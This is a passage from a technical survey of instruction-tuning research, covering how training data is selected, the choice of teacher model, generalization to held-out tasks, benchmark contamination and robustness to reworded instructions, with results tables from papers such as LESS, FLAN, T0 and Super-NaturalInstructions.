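Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Long Is More for Alignment*, tested the effect of choosing training pairs by response length alone. They trained Llama-2-7B on the 1,000 pairs with the longest responses among Alpaca's 52,000. With GPT-4 as judge, this model beat a LIMA-trained model in 46.3% of comparisons and lost in 28.3%, with the rest ties. It also beat models trained on all of Alpaca or on the 1,000 pairs that ChatGPT had scored highest.

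ChatGPT had graded most of the 1,000 longest pairs only 3.5 for accuracy, so AlpaGasus would have discarded them. Two methods can thus choose sets with little overlap from the same pool, and a judge can prefer a model trained on either set to one trained on the full pool.

An obvious worry is that model judges favour long answers, in which case training on long examples would raise a model's win rate without making it more useful. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues checked this in several ways:

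- They stopped the rival models from ending an answer before the 150th token, which made the answers about equally long. The judges still preferred the model trained on long examples.
- With Mistral-7B, they evened out the lengths through the prompt instead, asking one model for brevity and the others for a set number of paragraphs. The preference remained.
- People who had been told to ignore length preferred this model to the one trained on all of Alpaca in 71% of 425 judgments.
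- GPT-3.5 rewrote the 1,000 responses to improve their structure and detail. The win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 3.16% to 6.00%, although the trained model's answers became slightly shorter.

These checks make it unlikely that length bias explains the whole effect, but they don't show whether the answers are more correct or only better presented. The base model averaged 53.1% on four tests of knowledge and reasoning. Training on the longest pairs raised the average by about one point, as did training on the pairs ChatGPT rated highest. Training on LIMA raised it to 55.9%, and training on the rewritten pairs raised it to 56.4%. By this measure, LIMA's hand-picked examples were better than the long pairs in their original form, the reverse of GPT-4's ranking. The researchers left out GSM8K because all the models did badly on it.

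### Gradient influence on a target task

Unlike these methods, *LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) selects pairs for a particular task. It starts from a few examples of that task and searches a general pool for the pairs most likely to help with it.

The idea rests on gradients. The gradient of the loss on an example is a list of numbers showing how the loss would change if each weight increased slightly, and training moves the weights in the opposite direction. If a model takes one small training step on a candidate pair c, the loss on a target example t changes by roughly

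change in loss on t ≈ −η × (gradient on t · gradient on c)

where η is the learning rate and the dot stands for multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. If the gradients point in similar directions, the sum is positive and the loss on t falls. A pair can therefore help with a task without resembling it on the surface.

LESS applies this in four steps:

1. It trains a model briefly on a random 5% of the pool and saves four checkpoints, because gradients from an untrained base model are a poor guide.
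2. At each checkpoint, it calculates the update that each candidate would cause and compresses it to 8,192 numbers.
3. It compares each update with the average gradient of the target examples, and adds up the results over the checkpoints. It compares only directions, because short responses produce larger gradients and would otherwise crowd out long ones.
4. It trains the final model on the 5% of pairs with the highest scores.

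From a pool of about 270,000 pairs, LESS selected 5%, or about 13,500, for each target. The three targets, MMLU, BBH and TydiQA (questions about passages in nine languages), all had checkable answers. Llama-2-7B scored 3.7, 2.6 and 3.5 points higher on them, respectively, when trained on the selected pairs rather than random ones. Across three base models, the gains ranged from 0.6 to 3.7 points, and in five of nine cases the selected pairs also beat the full pool.

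Given a Bengali question about a passage, a method that selects training examples by shared words picked other Bengali tasks, such as filling in missing words. LESS picked an English question about a passage, which requires the same kind of reasoning.

Computing the gradients for LESS took 48 hours on one high-end GPU, though the results can be reused for new targets. LESS also scores pairs one at a time, so a duplicate of a high-scoring pair scores just as high, even though it adds little. Xia, Malladi and colleagues also acknowledge that a lower loss on the target examples doesn't always mean higher accuracy.

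### Random selection from large pools

Most of these methods are used to select from at most a few hundred thousand pairs. *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2024) tested six selection methods on OpenHermes, which has a million pairs, and on 440,000 English WildChat conversations. The researchers used each method to select 10,000 examples for training Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B, and also made five random selections from each pool. They evaluated the trained models only on tests with checkable answers, including GSM8K, HumanEval and IFEval.

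Only five of the 24 results beat the best of the five random selections, each by less than a point. The researchers also report that no method was significantly better than random. That test is weak because it pools scores from benchmarks that differ so much that they hide any difference between methods. The direct comparison with the random selections is more convincing.

This isn't a fair test of LESS, though, because LESS is designed to find data for a specific task. Xia, Yu and colleagues wanted a general assistant, so they gave LESS 1,000 random examples from the pool as its target.

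They conclude that diversity matters more than quality. When they first sorted OpenHermes into clusters of similar pairs and then took high-scoring pairs from each, six of eight results improved, but all eight remained below the average result from random selection. Random selection already preserves the pool's variety, which may be why it is hard to beat.

Llama-3-8B averaged 53.0 when trained on random selections of 10,000 pairs from OpenHermes and 57.2 when trained on the full set. The gap was larger on GSM8K, where it scored 54% to 60% with the random selections and 73% with the full set. This agrees with the evidence that mathematics scores keep improving with more examples after chat ratings have levelled off.

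Selecting examples by length worked better here than selecting them by the more elaborate scores. Choosing long examples from each cluster raised Llama-3-8B's average to 56.2 with OpenHermes and 55.5 with WildChat, above every random selection. Qwen2-7B showed no such benefit. No model judged these answers, so a judge model's bias toward long answers can't explain the gain. But 10,000 long examples contain more tokens than 10,000 average ones, so some of the gain may come from more training text.

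### When selection beats chance

Ivison, Zhang and colleagues tested methods for selecting data on a still larger pool of 5.8 million pairs, the unfiltered sources of the TÜLU 2 instruction set (*Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, 2025). Most methods did worse than random selection, and several got worse when the pool grew from 200,000 pairs to the full size.

One simple method, RDS+, kept improving as the pool grew. It passes every pair through the base model and averages the last layer's representations, giving later tokens more weight. It does the same for some examples of the target task. It then cycles through the target examples, adding the most similar pair still available for each, until the set is full. When Ivison and colleagues selected 10,000 pairs for each task separately, RDS+ averaged 46.4 with the smaller pool and 50.5 with the full one. LESS scored 44.2 with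 the smaller pool and needed too much compute to run on the full one.

Xia, Malladi and colleagues had found that an earlier version of the representation method, which used only the last token's representation, did no better than random selection. The averaging may explain some of the difference. *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026) also argues that researchers have underestimated such representations, and reports that compressing them improves selection.

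Ivison and colleagues then selected a single training set for all seven of their tests. Six have checkable answers, and the seventh, AlpacaEval, relies on a model judge. The table averages the six separately from AlpacaEval. The Llama-2-7B models were trained on 326,000 pairs, and the Llama-3.1-8B models on 939,000 pairs from the newer TÜLU 3 pool.

| Selection method | Llama-2: six tests | Llama-2: AlpacaEval | Llama-3.1: six tests | Llama-3.1: AlpacaEval |
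|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, balanced across sources | 48.2 | 43.2 | 75.0 | 72.4 |
| Official TÜLU set | 48.6 | 54.4 | 73.6 | 71.9 |
| RDS+, targets like the tests | 51.8 | 45.6 | 75.5 | 80.2 |
| RDS+, chat requests as targets | 48.9 | 59.4 | 64.5 | 84.5 |
| IFD | 32.2 | 57.4 | – | – |

Instruction-following difficulty (IFD) is the loss on a response given its instruction, divided by the loss on the response alone. A high value means the instruction hardly helps the model predict the response. Selecting the pairs with the highest values produced one of the best AlpacaEval scores and by far the worst average on the other tests. Test format may explain some of the low average, because two of the six tests require a short answer taken from a passage. But selection by IFD also led to a score almost six points below random selection on MMLU.

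On Llama-3.1, selecting for hard chat requests gave the highest AlpacaEval score, so anyone relying only on AlpacaEval's judge would have chosen this set. But it also lowered scores on the checkable tests by more than ten points.

RDS+ still beats random selection when the measure changes, at least on Llama-2, where it led by 3.6 points. On GSM8K alone, it scored 35.2 against 21.8 for random selection. On the newer model, it led by only half a point on the six tests, which could easily be chance, since RDS+ had a single training run. Its target examples also came from the same distributions as the tests, an advantage that a developer of a general assistant may lack. Selection also takes computing power, and Ivison and colleagues found that RDS+ made better use of that power than training on extra random data only when they selected roughly 326,000 pairs or more.

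### Do stronger teachers write better answers?

Most current instruction data comes from other models, so developers also have to choose a "teacher" to write the answers. In *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) tested whether the strongest available model is the best choice, using 20 teachers and five small base models of 1.5 to 4 billion parameters. The teachers all answered the same 100,000 instructions, and each base model was trained separately on each teacher's answers.

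Larger teachers often did worse than smaller ones from the same family. Gemma-2-9B was a better teacher than Gemma-2-27B for almost all the base models, and Llama-3.1-70B was better than Llama-3.1-405B. But smaller teachers aren't always better. In a separate comparison of seven teachers with a 4-billion-parameter student, Qwen2.5-72B had the highest average win rate, 16.2%, and did better than the 7-billion-parameter model from the same family. GPT-4 had the lowest, 5.7%.

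Xu and colleagues explain the pattern by compatibility, comparing it to giving a university textbook to a primary school pupil. They propose a score for a teacher's answers:

score = average reward / (1 + 3 × average loss)

The reward comes from a reward model, and the loss is the student's loss on the answers before training, which measures how well they fit the student. Ranking teachers by this score agreed well with the actual results, with an average rank correlation of 0.89 (1 would be perfect). But the reward alone reached 0.87, so measuring fit with the student added very little.

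Answer length is another possible explanation. Models judged every result, and only one of the two benchmarks corrected for length. Xu and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 did badly because its answers were shorter. They didn't test mathematics or complex reasoning in depth, so the study doesn't show that a weaker teacher produces a more capable student.

### Answers the student finds likely

*The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit* (Zhang, Dai and Peng, 2025) provides better evidence for fit because it uses checkable tests and controls for correctness. Its method, GRAPE, collects several answers to each instruction and keeps the one with the highest probability under the base model.

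The main experiment on GRAPE used about 80,000 problems in mathematics, coding and logic, with answers collected from several models and filtered for a valid final answer. It compared the answers GRAPE chose with those of the strongest teacher, Llama-3.1-405B, and with a random set three times as large. The scores below are averages over coding and mathematics tests.

| Base model | Strongest teacher | Three times the data | GRAPE |
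|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 32.7 | 32.7 | 36.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.8 | 31.7 | 41.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 18.9 | 19.0 | 24.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.9 | 39.4 | 56.7 |

The answers in every set had passed a check, so correctness is unlikely to explain these gaps. Length is a possible confounder. A response's total probability falls with every token, so GRAPE's formula may favour shorter solutions.

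The researchers also applied GRAPE to 350,400 instructions for which the TÜLU 3 and OLMo 2 data already contained several answers. On four tests with checkable answers (BBH, MMLU, MATH and LeetCode programming problems), models trained on the answers GRAPE selected had higher average scores than models trained on randomly chosen ones. The gain was 3.2 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 3.9 for Mistral-7B and 1.3 for Qwen2.5-7B.

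A model's own answers aren't necessarily the best training data for it, even if familiar answers are generally better. Zhang, Dai and Peng trained base models on answers from fine-tuned versions of the same models and got lower scores than with the original dataset. They attribute this to less variety in the solutions. Llama-3.1-8B scored 29.4, compared with 36.8 on the original data. Answers apparently need to be close to what the model would write but still contain something for it to learn. Even so, developers now train reasoning models partly on answers the models generate themselves, known as on-policy data.

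### Predicting success before training

Knowing in advance which dataset will work would save a lot of computing power. In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) looked for predictors by training more than 1,000 models on code, mathematics and general data under controlled conditions. Perplexity consistently predicted how well supervised fine-tuning worked, often better than surface similarity between the training data and the benchmark. This supports the idea that a dataset's value depends on how well the base model can already predict its text.

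They also found that some datasets helped with certain tasks on every base model, while the effect of other combinations of dataset and task varied a lot between models. A ranking of datasets made with one model may therefore not hold for another.

*Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that the choice of dataset explains 56–87% of the variation in final loss, while batch size and learning rate explain almost none. Some texts are easier to predict than others, so this doesn't mean that data matters that much for quality. The choice of dataset explained just as much of the variation in improvement over the starting loss, but that improvement doesn't measure how well a model answers either.

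*TuneAhead* (2026) tries to predict benchmark scores. Its main experiments use more than 1,300 versions of public instruction sets, with 500 to 25,000 examples each and up to 20% deliberately wrong labels. They mainly predict MMLU scores for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was already instruction-tuned, so the predictions may not carry over to turning a base model into an assistant.

The best predictors may also change with model size. In *What properties of reasoning supervision are associated with improved downstream model quality?*, Langner, Pihulski and colleagues (2026) trained models with 8 and 11 billion parameters on variants of a Polish reasoning dataset. Measures of how closely the data was aligned predicted success for the smaller model, while the larger one benefited from long, repetitive reasoning. The two models are so close in size that some other difference between them could just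 as well explain the result.

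## Does the training carry over to kinds of task it did not include?

No training set can cover every request users will make, so instruction tuning can only produce a general assistant if the model also gets better at tasks outside that set. Researchers check this with held-out tasks, which are kinds of task they keep out of the training data and use only for testing.

### One cluster removed at a time

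In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) designed the best-known test of whether the training carries over to new kinds of task, as part of Google's FLAN project. They sorted the project's 62 datasets into 12 clusters by type of task, such as translation, sentiment analysis and reading comprehension. They wrote ten instruction templates for each dataset, up to three of which turned the task around, for example by asking the model to write a film review instead of judging one. To test a cluster, they left it out, trained LaMDA-PT, a base model with 137 billion parameters, on the other clusters, and then tested the model on the one left out. They had to train a separate copy of the model for each cluster they tested.

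Some earlier work had called a dataset "unseen" if that particular dataset was missing from training. Wei and colleagues required that no dataset from the same cluster was in the training data. For natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the procedure was as follows:

1. They removed every inference dataset from the training data. They also removed the paraphrase cluster, because judging whether two sentences mean the same thing is a very similar task.
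2. They trained the model on the remaining clusters for 30,000 updates.
3. They gave it test items it had to answer from an instruction alone. One premise was "At my age you will probably have learnt one lesson", and the hypothesis was that it's not certain how many lessons you'll learn by your thirties. The prompt asked whether the premise entails the hypothesis and listed the permitted answers.
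4. They averaged the accuracy over the different templates.

The table shows accuracy in percent on four of the inference tests. LaMDA-PT, GPT-3 and FLAN had no worked examples in the prompt ("zero-shot"), while the models in the last column had trained on the task itself.

| Test | Guessing | LaMDA-PT (base) | GPT-3 | FLAN | Trained on the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI, round 2 | 33.3 | 39.9 | 35.4 | 43.9 | 48.3 |
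| ANLI, round 3 | 33.3 | 39.3 | 34.5 | 47.0 | 43.5 |
| CB | 33.3 | 42.9 | 46.4 | 64.1 | 93.6 |
| RTE | 50.0 | 73.3 | 63.5 | 78.3 | 92.5 |

FLAN improved on its base model in all four, although its instruction tuning included no inference tasks. On CB and RTE it was still far behind a model trained on the task. It looks competitive on ANLI partly because the comparison there is with a trained BERT-large, a much smaller model. The CB score is imprecise because the test has only 56 items and accuracy varied a lot between templates.

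Across all the clusters, FLAN beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. This count uses the template that did best on each dataset's development set, so it depends on having some labelled examples. GPT-3 is also a different base model, with 175 billion parameters, so the comparison with LaMDA-PT is a better guide to what the tuning added.

Instruction tuning probably added little translation skill. When Wei and colleagues asked the base model, LaMDA-PT, to translate "The dog runs" into French, it wrote that the dog runs after the cat. With GPT-3-style prompts, it scored 11.2 BLEU on English-to-French translation, and five worked examples raised this to 31.5. FLAN, the same model after instruction tuning on other tasks, scored 32.9 with no examples. The base model could evidently translate already, and the tuning made it do so when asked.

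However, worked examples didn't help LaMDA-PT on the first two rounds of ANLI, a natural language inference benchmark, where it scored 39.0 and 37.5 with them. FLAN scored 47.7 and 43.9 without any. Training on other tasks therefore helped more than a few examples in the prompt, although a better prompt might have closed the gap.

### What the gains depended on

Wei and colleagues next held out three clusters (inference, commonsense reasoning and questions about world knowledge) and trained on between one and seven of the others. Average performance on the held-out clusters rose as they added training clusters and was still rising at seven, though sentiment analysis contributed almost nothing. Using up to four datasets per cluster instead of one also raised the average by almost 10%, but writing more templates for each dataset made hardly any difference.

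The instructions mattered too. A copy of the model trained on inputs and outputs without instructions, such as an English sentence followed by its French translation, averaged 37.3 on four held-out clusters, against 55.2 for FLAN. That comparison is a little unfair, because the test was the first time this copy was given instructions. Another copy was given the name of the task and dataset before each input, in both training and testing, and averaged 47.0.

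This seems to conflict with Hewitt and colleagues' finding that a model can learn to follow instructions from responses alone. The results may differ because LIMA's long answers show how an assistant writes, whereas many of FLAN's are single labels such as "yes", from which a model can learn very little without the question.

Tuning helped much less on tasks that already consist of finishing a sentence or paragraph. FLAN beat its base model on only three of seven such tests, which covered commonsense reasoning and working out what a pronoun refers to. It gained a lot on StoryCloze, where the model picks the right ending to a short story (79.5 to 92.2), but fell slightly on HellaSwag (57.0 to 56.4) and Winogrande (68.3 to 67.3). Wei and colleagues argue that an instruction is largely redundant when the task is the same as the pre-training task.

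Another experiment suggests that training on other tasks makes a model quicker to learn a new one, besides helping it understand written instructions. The researchers replaced the instruction with a "soft prompt", a short series of vectors that training adjusts while the model's own weights stay fixed. With only 32 examples of the held-out task to learn from, FLAN reached 83.0% on RTE, while LaMDA-PT reached 52.4%, barely above guessing. With the full training set, the gap shrank to about ten points.

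FLAN still failed at some very simple requests. It couldn't return the second word of a sentence, and when a user asked for an answer in Danish, it translated the question into Danish instead.

### Does it only work in large models?

Wei and colleagues repeated the experiment with models of five sizes. Tuning clearly helped the models with 68 and 137 billion parameters on held-out tasks, but it made those with 422 million, 2 billion and 8 billion parameters worse at them. They suggested that learning the roughly 40 training tasks might use up a small model's whole capacity, leaving none for following instructions in general.

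Later work showed that this isn't a general limit. In *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) trained T0, an 11-billion-parameter model based on Google's earlier T5, on a similar mixture. They held out four kinds of task and tested a single model on all of them: inference, pronoun resolution, sentence completion, and deciding which sense of a word a sentence uses. T0 matched or beat GPT-3, which is about 16 times larger, on 9 of 11 datasets. A 3-billion-parameter version also improved with tuning.

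Sanh and colleagues offer two explanations for the conflict with FLAN. One is that T5 has a separate component for reading the input and had first learned to fill in missing passages, while LaMDA-PT had only learned to continue text. The other is that T0's prompts were more varied. One prompt is written as a Quora administrator asking whether to merge two questions. The researchers didn't test either explanation separately.

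T0 also did badly on HellaSwag, with a median accuracy of 33.7%. Removing the instructions from the prompts raised this to 57.9%, which fits Wei and colleagues' view of sentence completion. The same change made no real difference on Winogrande.

Flan-T5 extended the method to more tasks and still smaller models. In *The Flan Collection* (2023), Longpre, Hou and colleagues combined several earlier collections into one with 1,836 tasks and trained T5 models of five sizes on random subsets of it, starting with eight tasks. The Flan-T5 models have between 80 million and 11 billion parameters (*Transformer models*, 2023). Scores on MMLU, which was not in the training data, kept rising up to the full set of tasks for every model except the smallest, which peaked earlier. Even a model with 250 million parameters was still improving after several hundred tasks, which is hard to reconcile with the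 idea that learning 40 tasks uses up the capacity of an 8-billion-parameter model.

These were all T5 models, so the results don't show whether small models that only continue text behave differently. But Hewitt and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter models are of that type, and they began answering general requests after training only on poems or recipes. The harm Wei and colleagues observed probably came from something specific to their models or data.

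Longpre and colleagues also trained the 3-billion-parameter model without the turned-around tasks. Its MMLU score fell from 50.3 to 41.7, but its average on tasks it had trained on stayed at 73.8, so testing only on those tasks would have missed the benefit of the turned-around ones.

However, MMLU is a fairly lenient test of carry-over because the training collection includes plenty of question answering. MMLU would not count as unseen under FLAN's rule.

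### More tasks or more examples of each?

Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Super-NaturalInstructions*, built a benchmark to study this on a larger scale. Through a public call, they collected 1,616 tasks of 76 types from 88 contributors. Each task has a written definition, averaging 57 words, and usually a few correct and incorrect examples with explanations. The researchers held out the 154 tasks in 12 of these types for testing, and excluded any training task that shared a source dataset with a test task. This left 757 training tasks for the English part of the benchmark.

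Tk-Instruct is a T5 model trained on these tasks. The table shows ROUGE-L scores on the 119 held-out English tasks. ROUGE-L measures how much an answer overlaps with a reference answer. Each prompt contained the task's definition and two worked examples.

| Model | Parameters | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the answer from an example | – | 28.5 |
| T5, not instruction-tuned | 11 billion | 30.2 |
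| T0 | 11 billion | 32.3 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 45.0 |
| InstructGPT | 175 billion | 52.1 |
| Tk-Instruct | 11 billion | 62.0 |
| T5 trained on the test tasks | 11 billion | 74.3 |

Tuning on other tasks more than doubled T5's score and closed about 70% of the gap to a model trained on the test tasks. Tk-Instruct's lead over InstructGPT is less impressive because Tk-Instruct had been trained on hundreds of tasks in exactly the same format as the test. T0 had not been trained on that format, and it scored little better than the untuned model. Wang and colleagues suspect that T0's training prompts were too different in style from the test prompts, which raises the separate question of how well tuning carries over to new wordings and formats.

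The worked examples in the prompt also raised the score. A 3-billion-parameter version scored 45.0 when trained and tested with task definitions alone, 49.3 with two examples alone, and 54.3 with both.

Wang and colleagues then varied the amount of training data in two ways. When they added tasks, the score on held-out tasks rose roughly as

score ≈ a + b × log(number of training tasks)

so each doubling of the number of tasks added about the same number of points. A T5 model with under a billion parameters scored 48.0 after training on all 757 tasks, about the same as a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 128 (48.4). But when they added examples to each task, the score stopped improving at 64 examples per task.

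In Raghavendra and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, models kept getting more accurate over thousands of examples, but they were tested on the same task they had been trained on. Many examples of one task seem to help mainly with that task, while improvement on new kinds of task depends on training on many tasks.

### Counting the rules a model needs

Real tasks differ in so many ways that it's hard to isolate the effect of variety. Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024), in *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks*, therefore used an artificial task in which every instruction is a rule for replacing letters. For example, the rule "iss → art" turns "mississippi" into "martissippi", because it changes only the first match. They trained small models from scratch, so pre-training could not affect the results. Every training set had a million examples, and only the number of different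 rules varied. They then tested the models on unseen rules.

Models trained on fewer than 300 rules never learned to apply a new one, even with thousands of examples of each, while models trained on 1,000 or more always did, even with only a handful of examples of each. The change came abruptly at around 400 rules. Below that, the models had presumably memorised what to do with each rule instead of learning to read and apply it.

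Training on many rules wasn't enough if the rules were all alike. In one experiment, every training rule involved strings of repeated letters, such as "aaabbbccc". In others, the rules used repeating patterns, such as "abcabc", or mirrored ones. Models trained on one of these families could apply new rules from that family, but their accuracy on less restricted rules was zero. Combining the first two families didn't help. Models trained on all three could handle unrestricted rules if the training included enough rules.

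With 1,000 rules, accuracy fell sharply when a few rules made up most of the examples, because the rare ones hardly appeared, but with 10,000 or more rules the imbalance made little difference. This is encouraging for real training sets, where some kinds of request are always much more common than others.

The researchers found a similar pattern in pre-trained models. Llama-2-7B had to replace a word in a sentence and then encrypt the new word by shifting its letters along the alphabet. After training on few distinct instructions, it succeeded only when the sentence did not contain the word to be replaced and the right answer was to leave the sentence unchanged. In a follow-up, *Only-IF* (Zhang, Wang and Charton, 2024), Mistral-7B had to apply algebraic rules such as a² − b² = (a + b)(a − b) to long expressions. With the number of examples fixed at 50,000, training on more rules made it better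 at applying unfamiliar ones.

*Only-IF* also found that more variety does not always help. When the aim was to apply a particular set of rules to more complicated expressions, replacing some of the training examples with examples of unrelated rules helped, but replacing too many made the model worse.

These experiments provide the clearest evidence that variety matters more than repetition, but the exact thresholds are unlikely to apply to ordinary instruction tuning. A new replacement rule also differs much less from the training tasks than a new kind of task does. The model was already trained to make replacements, whereas FLAN had to infer from the instruction that it should compare two sentences.

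### What counts as unseen

All of these definitions consider only the instruction-tuning stage. A task missing from that stage may still have been common in pre-training, so success on it may show only that tuning made an existing skill easier to use. Sanh and colleagues point out that many websites list trivia questions with their answers, which amounts to training data for question answering. They suspect that such material explains much of large models' ability to handle new tasks. A strict definition would therefore count a task as unseen only if neither stage contained examples of it, but for most models nobody outside the company that trained them can check this.

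Wei and colleagues looked for test items in FLAN's pre-training data by searching for matching sequences of about 13 words. Removing the matching items didn't systematically lower the scores. This makes it less likely that FLAN had memorised answers, but it doesn't rule out that the model's training included other examples of the same task.

Li and Flanigan (2023), in *Task Contamination*, call that second possibility task contamination. They tested 12 models, from GPT-3 to Alpaca and Vicuna, on 16 classification datasets and compared results on datasets published before and after each model's training data ended. The models did much better on the older datasets. On datasets without signs of contamination, they rarely did significantly better than a program that always gives the most common label. The newer datasets were apparently no harder, since models fine-tuned on each dataset did equally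 well on old and new ones.

Li and Flanigan also found examples of the test tasks in instruction-tuning data. Vicuna's data contained 33 examples of RTE, and Vicuna scored 10.6% higher on that task than LLaMA, its base model. Alpaca's data contained none, and Alpaca gained 3.1%. But Alpaca gained 24.2% on another dataset, CREPE, with no CREPE examples in its data, so contamination can't account for every improvement. Publication dates aren't a perfect guide to contamination. GPT-3 models did suspiciously well on one dataset published after their training data ended, possibly because its creators had already run it through OpenAI's service.

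All of these models are now obsolete, and their poor results on new datasets don't predict how current models would perform. The warning about old benchmarks still applies, and is probably more important now that developers deliberately include questions and answers in pre-training data.

More recent comparisons use newer or altered tests. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) compares tuned and base versions across 16 models, with between 0.6 billion and a trillion parameters. The tests are standard mathematics problems, variants altered so that memorised solutions fail, and more than 1,000 clinical calculations. Each model gets 20 attempts at a problem, and one correct attempt is enough. This gives a base model credit for abilities it shows only occasionally, so the comparison is less likely to mistake easier access to an existing ability for a new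 skill. However, current instruction sets contain many mathematics problems, so the altered variants still test a kind of task that the training included.

*Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) comes closer to testing an unfamiliar task. It introduces a benchmark of models' knowledge of real-world probability distributions, released after the models it tests. On 94 of its harder tasks, every tuned model did at least as well as its base version, including models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, the size at which tuning had hurt FLAN-style models. On a number of tasks, tuning raised the score from zero. Some of the tuned models had also gone through reinforcement learning, so instruction tuning may not account for all of the improvement. All the tuned models still scored poorly, and a rise from zero could mean only that the tuned model gave an answer in a usable form where its base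 model had not.

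## Does it carry over to new wordings, output formats and constraints?

Even when a task is familiar, users rarely phrase it the way a training set does. Suppose a model has trained on film reviews with the instruction "Is the following review positive or negative?". A user's request can differ from this in three ways:

- **New wording:** "Decide whether this critic's verdict is positive or negative." The right answer stays the same.
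- **New output format:** "Return the verdict as JSON", a text format that programs can read, or "Rate the critic's opinion from 1 to 5". The judgement is the same, but the answer has to look different.
- **New constraint:** "Sum up the critic's verdict in one sentence without using the word 'good'." The answer has to meet an extra condition.

Success on held-out tasks doesn't show whether a model can handle new wordings, output formats and constraints, because the test instructions often resemble the training ones in style and layout.

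### Training with missing or false instructions

In *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, Kung and Peng (2023) altered the instructions in the training data to test how much a model depends on them. They trained a T5 model with 770 million parameters on 756 tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions and tested it on 119 others.

One experiment cut down the tasks' written definitions. Classification tasks kept only the list of permitted labels, and free-text tasks had no definition at all. Models trained and tested this way did almost as well as models that had the full definitions. Another experiment kept the definitions but replaced the worked example in each training prompt with one that had the right form and the wrong answer. The answers the model was trained to produce stayed correct. The wrong worked examples made almost no difference with up to 50 training examples per task,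 and did only slight harm with 200.

To find out where the gains came from, Kung and Peng compared the models with a program that picks one of the permitted labels at random.

| Classification tasks | Answers that were permitted labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| T5, not instruction-tuned | 27% | 12.8% |
| Trained on 1 example per task | 97% | 43% |
| Trained on 200 examples per task | – | 52% |
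| Random guessing | 100% | 42.6% |

After very little training, the model had learned to answer with a label but picked the correct one no more often than chance. Format also explains part of T0's poor result in Wang and colleagues' comparison. Only 65% of T0's classification answers were permitted labels, and its accuracy was 34%, worse than guessing. When software restricted its answers to the permitted labels, accuracy rose to 51%.

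This doesn't mean that models learn only the format. The model trained on 200 examples per task did clearly better than guessing. The prompts with shortened definitions still contained two correct worked examples, from which a model could infer the task. When Kung and Peng put false examples in the test prompts, every model did worse, so the models were using the content of the examples. Alpaca, which was not trained on this collection, dropped from 44.4 to 34.8 on free-text tasks without the definitions. The study shows that a model can get much of the benefit without definitions, but it doesn't show that models ignore definitions when they are provided.

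### Reworded instructions

Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023), in *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, measured the effect of wording. They asked 36 graduate students in language processing to write instructions for the tasks in MMLU and in part of BIG-bench, a large collection of varied tasks, and compared these with instructions from the models' training data. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

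| Model | Familiar instructions | New instructions | Largest loss on one type of task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, 3 billion parameters | 57.3 | 54.2 | 5.5 |
| Flan-T5, 11 billion | 61.4 | 59.2 | 3.4 |
| T0++, 11 billion | 52.6 | 49.8 | 11.4 |
| Alpaca, 7 billion | 44.1 | 38.5 | 15.7 |
| Alpaca, 13 billion | 49.1 | 43.9 | 14.0 |

The average loss in the table is 3.8 points, less than the "over five points" in the study's text. The loss comes from wrong answers, not badly formatted ones, because the researchers took whichever permitted answer the model gave the highest probability.

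Accuracy also varied more across new instructions. For the larger Flan-T5 on BIG-bench question answering, the standard deviation was 1.8 points across familiar instructions and 8.5 across new ones, so a user's choice of words could affect the result a lot.

Some of the loss may come from how specific the new instructions were, rather than their wording. The familiar instructions fit any task of a given type, while the students wrote theirs for particular BIG-bench tasks. On MMLU, where the students also wrote general instructions, no model lost more than 2.2 points. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the new instructions being more similar to the familiar ones.

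On seven BIG-bench datasets, the larger Flan-T5 did better on average with a familiar instruction for the wrong task than with a new instruction for the right one, as long as the wrong task had the same output format. This fits Kung and Peng's suspicion that such models use an instruction partly as a cue to the kind of answer expected.

The performance gap between familiar and new instructions was no smaller for models with 11 billion parameters than for models with 80 million. Adding a worked example to the prompt reduced the gap slightly.

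The researchers also tried to train the weakness away. GPT-4 paraphrased the instructions of about 1,000 training examples, and the model then trained on

loss = usual loss + 0.8 × difference in predictions

where the last term measures how far the model's next-token probabilities under a paraphrase differ from those under the original instruction. Training adjusted only a soft prompt and left the model's own weights alone. On BIG-bench with new instructions, Alpaca-7B improved from 42.9 to 46.6 and the smaller Flan-T5 from 51.9 to 53.7. Ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights on the same paraphrases lowered Flan-T5's score to 42.3, so adding paraphrases to the training data isn't automatically a remedy.

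### Putting loss on the instruction

Another possible remedy is to change which tokens count in the loss. Shi, Yang and colleagues, in *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (2024), counted the instruction as well as the response and left out only the chat template's markers:

loss = −Σ log p(token | all earlier tokens), summed over instruction and response

They compared the two methods on Llama-2-7B with seven training sets, three of which appear below. The first score is an average over 18 tests of knowledge, reasoning and other abilities, and the second is the AlpacaEval win rate.

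| Training set | 18 tests, standard loss | 18 tests, instruction included | AlpacaEval, standard loss | AlpacaEval, instruction included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13,533 pairs that LESS selected for MMLU | 47.2 | 47.8 | 4.4 | 9.8 |
| 9,229 pairs from Dolly, a human-written set | 45.5 | 48.0 | 21.5 | 30.8 |
| LIMA | 48.8 | 49.6 | 33.1 | 32.9 |

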